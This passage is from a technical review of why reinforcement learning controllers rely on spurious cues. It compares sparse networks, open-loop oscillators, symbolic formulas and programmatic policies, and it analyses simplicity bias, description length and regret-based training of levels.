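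*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) applied dynamic sparsity to agents that learn their reward from judgements about which behaviour is better. When 90% of the inputs were noise, both the agent and the network that predicted its reward gained connections to the relevant inputs.

Randomly deleting connections can help even without added noise, but only if the network is large enough. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that fully connected SimBa networks got worse beyond about 17 million parameters. Deleting a large share of the connections before training raised returns by up to 40% on hard tasks in networks of 109 million parameters, but lowered returns in networks of 4.5 million. These were again scores on the training tasks.

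Unlike spurious features, ANF's noise inputs carried no information about the right action during training, so strengthening the connections to them didn't help the agent. Song and colleagues' changing inputs did carry such information, and so does the shadow in the driving simulator. ANF keeps whichever connections have grown strong, so it would probably keep those from the shadow. It also doesn't prepare an agent for a sudden change in what its inputs mean. When Grooten and colleagues shuffled the inputs every million steps, performance dropped sharply each time, and the ANF agents recovered only by learning again, though faster than fully connected ones.

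## Are controllers with few parameters more robust than neural networks?

The pruned networks in the noise tests still had thousands of parameters, but some controllers that walk, balance or drive have only a few dozen. Several of these small controllers handled faulty sensors, unfamiliar race tracks or the move from simulation to a real robot far better than deep networks did. Others failed after a small change to the simulator that hardly affected deep networks. The small controllers usually differed from the networks in other ways, such as which sensors they used and how fast they moved, so their size may not explain either result.

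### Linear controllers and varied training

In a linear controller, each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear controllers on six simulated robots, along with radial-basis controllers, which pass the observations through a fixed set of random sine waves before taking the weighted sum. The linear controllers were competitive with published neural networks on most of the tasks, and the radial-basis controllers beat the networks on five of the six.

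Standard training made these controllers brittle. A walking robot that had always started upright fell over after a small push and couldn't get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then varied the starting positions, for example by starting some episodes with the robot lying on the ground. Controllers trained this way resisted pushes better, although they had never been pushed in training. The radial-basis controllers were the most robust, but they also needed varied starts to perform best. On the harder version of the walking task, the linear controller could get up and move forward, but it didn't learn as efficient a gait as the neural network. The researchers found no compelling evidence for deep networks on these tasks, and varied training seems to have mattered more than the type of controller.

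### Walking without observations

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave their controllers no observations at all. Each joint follows its own wave:

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i.

Here q_i is the target angle of joint i, a_i is the size of its swing, b_i is the middle of the swing, and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one of two speeds:

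dθ_i/dt = ω_swing if sin(θ_i + φ_i) > 0, and ω_stance otherwise.

A leg can therefore move forward quickly and push back slowly. If ω_swing corresponds to two cycles per second and ω_stance to one, the swing takes 0.25 seconds and the stance takes 0.5. All the joints share these two speeds, which keeps the number of parameters small.

The researchers fitted the parameters with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method. In each round, it runs the robot with 30 different sets of parameter values, then shifts the next round's values towards those that produced the highest returns. It uses only the total return of each episode, so it needs no critic or temporal-difference learning.

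A standard motor controller then turns the target angles into torques:

torque = k_p · (target angle − actual angle) − k_d · (joint speed).

This step uses measurements from the joints, so the system is open-loop only in that sensor readings cannot change the robot's target angles. Raffin and colleagues count the motor controller as part of the robot because many real robots have one built in.

They compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms on five simulated robots, using ten random seeds each. ARS, one of these algorithms, trains linear controllers by random search. The average returns after a million steps of training were:

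| Robot | SAC | PPO | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant** | 4,514 | 796 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| **Hopper** | 4,039 | 1,817 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| **Swimmer** | 240 | 334 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| **Walker** | 3,192 | 1,817 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical, including their margins of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Overall, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO and clearly worse than SAC. On average, the oscillators had 1/7 as many parameters as the ARS controllers, 1/800 as many as PPO's and 1/27,000 as many as SAC's.

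The oscillators work with so few parameters because their designers already knew that walking and swimming are rhythmic. The choice of parameters also matters. The swimming robot has two joints, so its controller has only one adjustable timing difference. When the researchers set this difference to zero, the return fell from 356 to −82.

### Ignoring one sensor or having none

Raffin and colleagues disturbed one sensor, a position reading, by adding noise or by fixing its value at zero or five. SAC's performance fell rapidly. PPO and ARS were more robust but also got worse. The oscillators were unaffected because their target angles don't depend on any sensor and the tests didn't disturb the joint measurements that the motor controller uses.

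The researchers also trained SAC with noise on that one sensor. These controllers learned to disregard the sensor and performed well even when it was noisy, so good performance on these tasks didn't require it. Ordinary SAC had nevertheless become highly sensitive to it. Relying on the sensor did no harm while its readings were accurate, but it lowered the return once they were noisy. Sparse networks that drop their connections to noisy inputs avoid this problem.

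Raffin and colleagues call the sensor uninformative, but their result shows only that it was unnecessary. It may have duplicated accurate information from the other sensors. The remedy also required the designers to add noise during training to the same sensor they later disturbed. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, training with general noise did not protect controllers when a correlation no longer held.

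The oscillators and the noise-trained SAC controllers were robust for different reasons. A car that follows a recorded sequence of steering commands is unaffected when the shadow moves, but a gust of wind could push it out of its lane because it can't detect its offset. It could correct its course if it had instead learned to ignore the shadow and steer by its offset. Random pushes likewise lowered the oscillators' scores. Raffin and colleagues note that open-loop control can't recover from a fall, and they suggest combining it with feedback. An open-loop controller's resistance to sensor noise is therefore no evidence that simplicity helps a controller rely on the right inputs.

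### From simulation to a real robot

Raffin and colleagues also trained both kinds of controller in a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its eight joints, then ran them on the real robot. The simulation left out the behaviour of the motors, and training included no random variation in the physics. These are the average speeds over ten test runs:

| Controller | Simulation | Real robot | Share of speed kept |
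|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC** | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 5% |
| **Oscillators** | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 65% |

The oscillators produced the fastest walking gait recorded on this robot. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, which made the real robot jerk and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators' commands are smooth by design, which may explain their advantage better than having few parameters or using no observations. A larger controller with smooth commands might also have transferred well, but the experiment did not include one.

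### Short formulas with persistent failures

Small controllers that do use observations can be less robust than deep networks. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, compared deep networks with small networks and short formulas on two balancing tasks. In one, a motor must swing a pendulum up and hold it there. One of their formulas for the motor's torque was

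[(−10.59ω − 42.47 sin θ) · cos θ + 1.2 sin θ] / 5.06,

where θ is the pendulum's angle from upright and ω is how fast it turns. In the other task, a moving cart must swing up a pole and balance it.

The distribution shift in this study was a change in how the simulator calculates motion. A simulator moves time forward in small steps. The explicit Euler method calculates each new position from the old velocity, while the semi-implicit method updates the velocity first and uses the new value. Both approximate the same physics, so a robust controller should work with either. The average returns were:

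| Controller | Pendulum: training method | Pendulum: other method | Cart and pole: training method | Cart and pole: other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short formula** | −165 | −659 | 334 | 220 |
| **Small network** | −157 | −304 | 333 | 273 |
| **Deep network** | −149 | −138 | 383 | 381 |

The small networks had 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart. On the pendulum, all three controllers did about equally well under the training method, so their training scores did not indicate that the formula would do much worse under the other method.

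The researchers then searched for starting positions that led to especially bad runs. They call a run a persistent solution if it stays at least a set distance from the target for the whole episode. They found such runs even in the unchanged training simulator. Over 1,000 steps, the worst pendulum runs they found scored −9,870 for a short formula, −927 for the small network and −426 for the deep one.

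Some of the formulas' bad runs repeat forever, and Cyranka and colleagues proved this with computer assistance. Suppose x lists the states in a suspected loop. They define a function G that compares each state in the list with the state the simulator would produce from the one before it. G(x) is zero exactly when the loop is real. A numerical search finds only an approximate loop x̄, so they study the correction

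T(x) = x − A · G(x),

where A is a matrix chosen to make the correction accurate. If the correction moves x̄ by at most Y, and T shrinks the distance between nearby points by at least a factor Z below 1, there is exactly one real loop nearby, within Y/(1 − Z) of x̄. With Y = 10⁻⁸ and Z = 0.5, for example, the real loop is within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the approximate one. The computer checks these conditions with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit so that rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof.

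They proved that a formula from earlier research has such loops under the explicit method. One of their own formulas has them even under the method and step size used in training. The loops are stable, meaning a run that starts near one stays near it, so small disturbances do not move the pendulum out of the loop.

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their average scores fit this conclusion, but some of their worst cases do not. When they tested the cart with the other method, the worst run they found had a penalty of about 2.7 million for the small network, compared with 41,000 for the formula. The deep network also had very bad runs when the simulator used smaller time steps.

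The controllers differed in training as well as size. The deep network learned from reward, while the researchers fitted the smaller controllers to the network's actions and then tuned them to get more reward in the training simulator. This tuning may have fitted them to that simulator's errors. All the controllers received the relevant angles and speeds, so the formulas failed because they responded badly to these inputs.

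### Chaotic motion under deep controllers

Deep controllers have a stability problem of their own. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly two nearly identical runs drift apart. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny gap between them grows:

λ₁ = (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / gap at the start),

for a very small starting gap and a very large t. If λ₁ = 0.16, a gap grows about 3,000-fold in 50 steps, since e^(0.16 × 50) = e⁸. If λ₁ is negative, the runs come together again. Motion is chaotic when λ₁ is positive but the runs stay within a limited region, as they do when a robot keeps walking but its exact movements become unpredictable.

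The researchers tested SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains on the model's predictions. With no controller acting, λ₁ was about zero in all seven tasks, so the robots alone did not amplify small changes. SAC and TD3 produced stable motion in three simple tasks, but all three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four walking, standing and running tasks. For one SAC controller, changing a walking robot's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a very different run after about 50 steps and could greatly change the total reward.

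Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3. From the same starting state, its model predicts three possible futures, and the penalty grows with the differences between them. The penalty lowered λ₁ in six of the seven tasks and raised the return under sensor noise in four of the six tasks tested with noise.

The two improvements did not always occur together, though. The penalty reduced λ₁ most in the standing task, from 0.169 to 0.065, but did not improve the return under noise. In the pole swing-up task, λ₁ rose slightly, yet the return under noise improved. A low exponent also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the pendulum's stable loops keep nearby runs close together even though the controller fails. Young and Pugeault did not test small controllers, so their results don't show whether fewer parameters would reduce chaos.

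### Controllers written as programs

A short program can be easier to read than a network, and several studies reported that programs also generalise better. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. They trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that copied its actions. During the search, they let each candidate program drive and recorded what the network would have done in the situations the program reached. This gave them examples of how to recover from the program's mistakes.

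The resulting program for acceleration used only 2 of the 29 available sensors:

acceleration = 3.97e + 0.01 × (sum of the last five values of e) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed),

where e is a target engine speed minus the current one. The target is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The programs and the networks compared as follows:

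| Test | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| **Lap time on the easier training track** | 54 s | 62 s |
| **Lap time on the harder training track** | 110 s | 159 s |
| **Four unfamiliar tracks** | Crashed on all four | Finished all four |
| **Distance on the easier track with two sensors often blocked** | 21 m | 1,976 m |

The program relied most on the two blocked sensors, so ignoring them does not explain why it drove further. Its slower driving and smoother steering may have given it more margin for error. A later method from *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found programs that crashed less often than networks on unfamiliar tracks, but according to the paper, their generalisation still left much room for improvement.

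Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and can sense only nearby walls and markers. Their method used randomly generated programs to learn how to represent a program as a list of numbers, then searched over such lists for a program that earned a high reward. Programs found on 8 by 8 and 12 by 12 grids solved a maze and a stair-climbing task perfectly on 100 by 100 grids. A recurrent network given the same local information solved the small maze but scored only 0.04 out of 1 on the large one, so limiting the network's inputs was not enough to make it generalise.

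### Was it the program, the inputs or the reward?

In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2025, revised 2026), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues argue that differences in training caused much of the gap. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning conditions unlike those in training.

In TORCS, the researchers changed the reward so that networks learned to drive more cautiously. In the 2025 version, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete laps of the easier training track. Of these, 76% also completed one unfamiliar track and 69% completed another. Only 4 of 15 networks learned the harder training track, but all 4 could drive on both of its test tracks. The programs were more dependable, since all three that the researchers tested generalised. But changing the reward was enough to make many networks generalise, so a network's form does not prevent generalisation. The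 researchers suspect that the programs might also crash on new tracks if they were better at maximising speed on the training track.

In Karel, the researchers gave a simple network the robot's nearby observations and its previous action. The previous action matters because the robot's surroundings can look the same whether it is going up or down the stairs. This network generalised to the large grids and did better than the programs. The earlier recurrent network received the same nearby observations but had to learn what to remember, so the new network's success seems to depend on both its limited inputs and its simple form of memory.

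The third task, Parking, requires a car to leave a space between two parked cars. Training used gaps of 12 to 13.5 units, and testing used gaps of 11 to 12. The 2025 results were:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in testing | Controllers that solved all 100 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programs** | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| **Networks (DQN)** | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

The programs' success rate fell much less than the networks' from training to testing, but largely because it was so low in training. The networks had a slightly higher average success rate in testing, though only programs ever solved every case. With so few controllers, this last difference could easily be due to chance.

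Writing the controller as a program may still have contributed to the original gap by influencing the other two factors. A short program can use only a few inputs, whereas a standard network receives all of them and can easily pick up accidental correlations. A program that can't express the fastest driving style may also drive more cautiously. In TORCS and Karel, however, designers could give networks similar advantages without turning them into programs.

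*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* sets out two conditions for generalisation: a controller must be able to express a solution that generalises, and training must be able to find it. Programs may have a clearer advantage when the solution needs an organised memory. To test this, Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with wide, open spaces, where following a wall no longer works. A search method that uses a language model to write programs found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that keeps a queue of places to explore. This algorithm solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while recurrent networks failed on most mazes of either size. But the comparison favours the program because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells.

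## When does a preference for simplicity select the spurious feature?

A preference for simplicity makes a controller ignore some inputs. Whether the car's controller ignores the shadow or the offset depends on how complex each is under the chosen measure and how often the two conflict during training.

### A price on the offset and the shadow

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the car's return is the share of steps on which it nudges the right way. The offset is always right, so it earns 1, and the controller spends 3 bits on it, enough to tell eight positions in the lane apart. The shadow takes 1 bit, for its side, and earns p, the share of training in which it points the right way. If each bit costs c, the two rules score

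offset: 1 − 3c, and shadow: p − c.

The offset wins only if 1 − 3c is larger than p − c, which means

c < (1 − p)/2.

| Share of training in which the shadow is right (p) | The offset wins if the price per bit is below |
|---|---|
| **0.80** | 0.10 |
| **0.90** | 0.05 |
| **0.98** | 0.01 |
| **1** | No positive price |

At p = 0.98 and a penalty weight of 0.02, a controller that steers by the offset scores 0.94 and one that steers by the shadow scores 0.96. The penalised objective therefore selects the shadow, even though the car then steers the wrong way on one step in fifty. At p = 1, it selects the shadow for any positive penalty weight.

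In general, a simplicity penalty selects the spurious feature when the penalty per bit exceeds the return lost by using that feature, divided by the extra bits that the core feature needs. If the core feature needs fewer bits than the spurious one, as the offset does compared with a memorised set of trees and signs, the penalty favours the core feature.

The example assumes that training finds the highest-scoring rule, that the controller uses one feature all the time, and that the encoder can't shorten the offset. With only two actions, the controller needs only the side of the centre the car is on, which takes 1 bit. If the encoder learned to discard the rest of the offset, the shadow would lose its advantage and the two rules would tie at p = 1. A measure based on rule length could still favour the shadow, because finding the lane centre in a camera image takes more computation than finding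 a dark patch.

In the adjusted reward of Robust Predictable Control, λ has the same role as c, but the algorithm raises λ until the controller stays within a limit on bits per step. If the observations were unpredictable, a limit below 3 bits per step would prevent this controller from using the offset at every step, however often the shadow was misleading.

### When more data helps and when it harms

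Marty and colleagues explain simplicity bias with the minimum description length principle, which Moskovitz and colleagues used for their default policies. Here the hypothesis is a rule for predicting labels from images, and the data are the correct labels. The total length of this two-part code is

L(rule) + Σ −log₂ q(label | image),

where L(rule) is the length of the rule's description and q is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. On average, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, this equals

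L(rule) + N·D,

where N is the number of examples and D is the number of extra bits per label that the rule needs because its predictions are imperfect. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so the rule with the shortest total can change as N grows.

Suppose a car learns by copying a human driver who has a few odd habits at particular trees and signs. With invented costs, the totals in bits are:

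| Rule | L | D | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow** | 50 | 0.5 | **100** | 5,050 | 500,050 |
| **Offset** | 250 | 0.01 | 251 | **350** | 10,250 |
| **Offset plus memorised trees and signs** | 2,250 | 0 | 2,250 | 2,250 | **2,250** |

The offset gives the shortest total between about 408 and 200,000 examples. Below that range, more data helps because the shadow's errors add up until the longer rule gives a shorter total. Above it, more data harms because memorising the driver's habits shortens the total further, and those habits may be useless on other roads. Marty and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a learner from complex spurious features. This would be difficult to do deliberately because the range depends on features the designer may not know about.

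If the shadow were always right, its D would be zero and its total would stay at 50 bits, so more data of the same kind would never make the offset the shorter rule.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured the description length of each feature. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only that feature predicted the label, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned the feature. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples.

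In the first test, a digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour matched the label in 75% of images. In the second, the images came from two equally common groups in which each colour indicated opposite labels, so colour alone did not predict the label. Each image also had a watermark, one of 50 patterns used for its group, that identified the group. Watermark and colour together predicted every label, while shape predicted only 85% of them because the researchers had flipped some labels.

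The researchers trained new networks at each dataset size, then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images to see which one mattered most. Networks switched from relying on colour to shape in the first test and from shape to the watermark in the second, close to the predicted dataset sizes. Making the colour less reliable caused the first switch to happen at a smaller dataset size, and adding more watermark patterns caused the second to happen at a larger one. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a jump because it covers only rules that use separate features.

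This is good evidence that how fast a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will rely on when both are present. It is weaker evidence for other measures of simplicity, because the description lengths came from the same kind of network as the one being tested. The networks were also all small classifiers with two hidden layers.

### What must hold for controllers?

The compression account assumes that examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. But a controller changes its own data as it learns, and may stop visiting the situations that would correct it, as the agent in the T-Maze did. More data helps a controller only if it keeps encountering situations in which the spurious rule fails.

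Those failures must also reduce reward. Every badly predicted label adds to a classifier's loss, but a controller may take a wrong action and recover without losing any reward. The disadvantage of relying on the shadow is therefore the return lost, which could be close to zero even if the shadow is often misleading.

Finally, the training algorithm must behave roughly like a learner that seeks the shortest total description. Elliott and colleagues' free-energy formula expresses a similar trade-off for controllers, but it also describes an idealised learner. Nobody has shown that PPO or SAC switches features at the points a two-part code predicts.

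### A brighter pixel reverses the result

Even in classifiers, the same bias can help or harm depending on the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* compares two training algorithms that differ in how evenly they learn features. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes weights in proportion to the gradient, so it learns features with a strong effect on the loss fastest. Muon rescales each update so that all its main directions have equal size.

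In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns features one after another, and the time before it learns a feature of strength s is proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of the Muon optimizer strengthens all features at the same rate and finishes learning each one in a time proportional to √s. If two features have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to get to the weak one as to the strong one, while simplified Muon finishes the weak one in half the time it needs for the strong one.

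The researchers then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Every training image also had one lit pixel, whose position identified the digit. To measure how much the networks relied on the digit's shape, the researchers tested them on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on pixel-free images because the digit's shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned the strongest feature first. Once the pixel was bright enough, SGD learned it before the shape, and Muon did better. The same pattern appeared when only 90% or 95% of training images contained the pixel and accuracy was measured on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit.

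The comparison used each network's best accuracy during training. A designer who didn't know about the pixel would have no pixel-free images and so couldn't tell when to stop training. The pixel was equally simple to use at any brightness, since its position identified the digit. The result depended on the strength of each feature, which a penalty on bits or program length would not measure.

The result may matter for controllers because many of them are trained with Adam, another common algorithm, which also did worse than SGD in some of these tests. Nobody has run the comparison on a controller.

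### Choosing a different bias

A designer can also change which functions a network learns easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its input. The standard choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which favours simple functions.

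Their method learns a replacement activation function, whose shape depends on about 50 adjustable points, in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a new network with the points fixed, and the outer loop moves them to improve performance on examples held out from training. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

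*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* reports that learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU for classifying images, and some closely resembled a popular smooth version of it. When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned functions raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 42.9% to 54.1%. Across the image datasets, the better networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, the best level of complexity varied by dataset.

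The researchers also joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, as in the 2020 experiments on simplicity bias, but used all ten classes of each. A ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs predicted the label. One learned activation function made networks rely more on the photographs, and another more on the digits. The shift towards photographs also depended on stopping training early, because with enough further training the networks came to rely mainly on the digits again.

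The outer loop learned the function that favoured photographs from held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label. The designer therefore had to know which feature the model should use and have examples that separated it from the other. Someone with such examples could also add them to the training data.

### A smoothness penalty that did not help

Zhang and colleagues expected their penalty on effective degree to fail when the simpler feature was the less reliable one. They tested it on joined images from two classes, using a vision transformer, a standard type of image network:

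| Test images | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 99.85% | 99.90% |
| **Digits randomized** | 48.05% | 47.95% |
| **Photographs randomized** | 99.85% | 99.90% |

Both networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and the penalty made no difference. The unpenalised network already scored at chance without the digit, so this test couldn't show whether the penalty would strengthen a weaker reliance on a simple feature. The penalty had improved scores on new Procgen levels and altered photographs, but it didn't reduce reliance on the shortcut here.

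### Searching for situations where the cue fails

A designer can change the levels a learner trains on instead of its preference for simplicity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train agents by minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest and the agent learns to reduce that regret. Neither process requires identifying the spurious feature.

A mouse that always goes to the corner has low average regret if the cheese is rarely elsewhere. If an adversary picks only the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the average regret becomes large, and always going to the corner no longer looks nearly optimal.

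Their theorem says that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any later mix of the available levels. The proof has two steps:

regret on the later levels ≤ regret on the worst mix of levels ≤ lowest achievable worst-case regret + ε.

A policy that can observe which level it is in can act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero and regret on the later levels is at most ε. If the agent can't observe everything that matters, this bound increases by the regret that no policy could avoid.

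The theorem assumes that training can include the levels where the substitute goal fails, that the reward is correct on those levels, and that an adversary always finds the worst levels. A version with a weaker bound covers imperfect adversaries. The theorem makes no assumption about which features are simple.

Real training falls short of this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested PPO agents in three gridworlds, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from its substitute. One group of agents trained on randomly drawn levels, and the others used one of two regret-based methods, PLR or ACCEL. PLR stores high-regret levels and replays them. ACCEL also edits stored levels to create similar ones.

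| Task | Substitute goal | Share of separating levels needed with random draws | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese in the corner** | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| **Cheese on a dish** | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than random draws |
| **Keys and chests** | Collect too many keys | About 10% | Depended on how well the method estimated regret |

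The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each level. It remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible return for every level. The practical alternative compares the agent's recent average return on a level with the highest return it has achieved there.

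That estimate failed in the keys task. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance, so its best past return was often far below what was possible. The estimated regret was therefore small, and the adversary did not select the levels most needed for training. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than drawing levels at random.

Some agents trained on high-regret levels also still failed to reach the cheese at certain positions. The methods for finding these levels took about twice as long as drawing levels at random, because they also had to test levels.

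The choice of regret also matters. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can pick mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Agents trained this way performed badly on all kinds of level.

### When the cue is always right

If a cue and the core feature agree throughout training, a controller earns the same reward using either one and may rely on both, as in Song and colleagues' linear problem. A penalty on each bit would then favour whichever feature needs fewer bits. This could lead the car to rely entirely on the shadow instead of partly.

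The same penalty would help if the cue were the memorised trees and signs, because the offset is much simpler. A simplicity prior has the advantage of needing no new training situations, but the designer has to know, or guess correctly, that the core feature is the simpler one under the chosen measure.

Varied training can determine which feature the controller learns, regardless of which is simpler, but only if some situations separate the two. PLR can't replay a level that never appears. When no training level had the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL succeeded when its edits could move the cheese, but not when they could change only the walls and the mouse's starting position. For the car, the simulator would have to be able to move the sun, and the reward would have to remain correct when the sun moved. A designer with recordings from only one time of day can't separate the features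 by replaying them.

Situations that separate the features do not always need to be common. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped. But making these situations more common allows a stronger simplicity prior. In the penalty-per-bit example, if the shadow fails in 30% of training instead of 2%, the highest safe penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.15. A designer could then set the penalty high enough to discourage memorising trees and signs without making the shadow the better choice.
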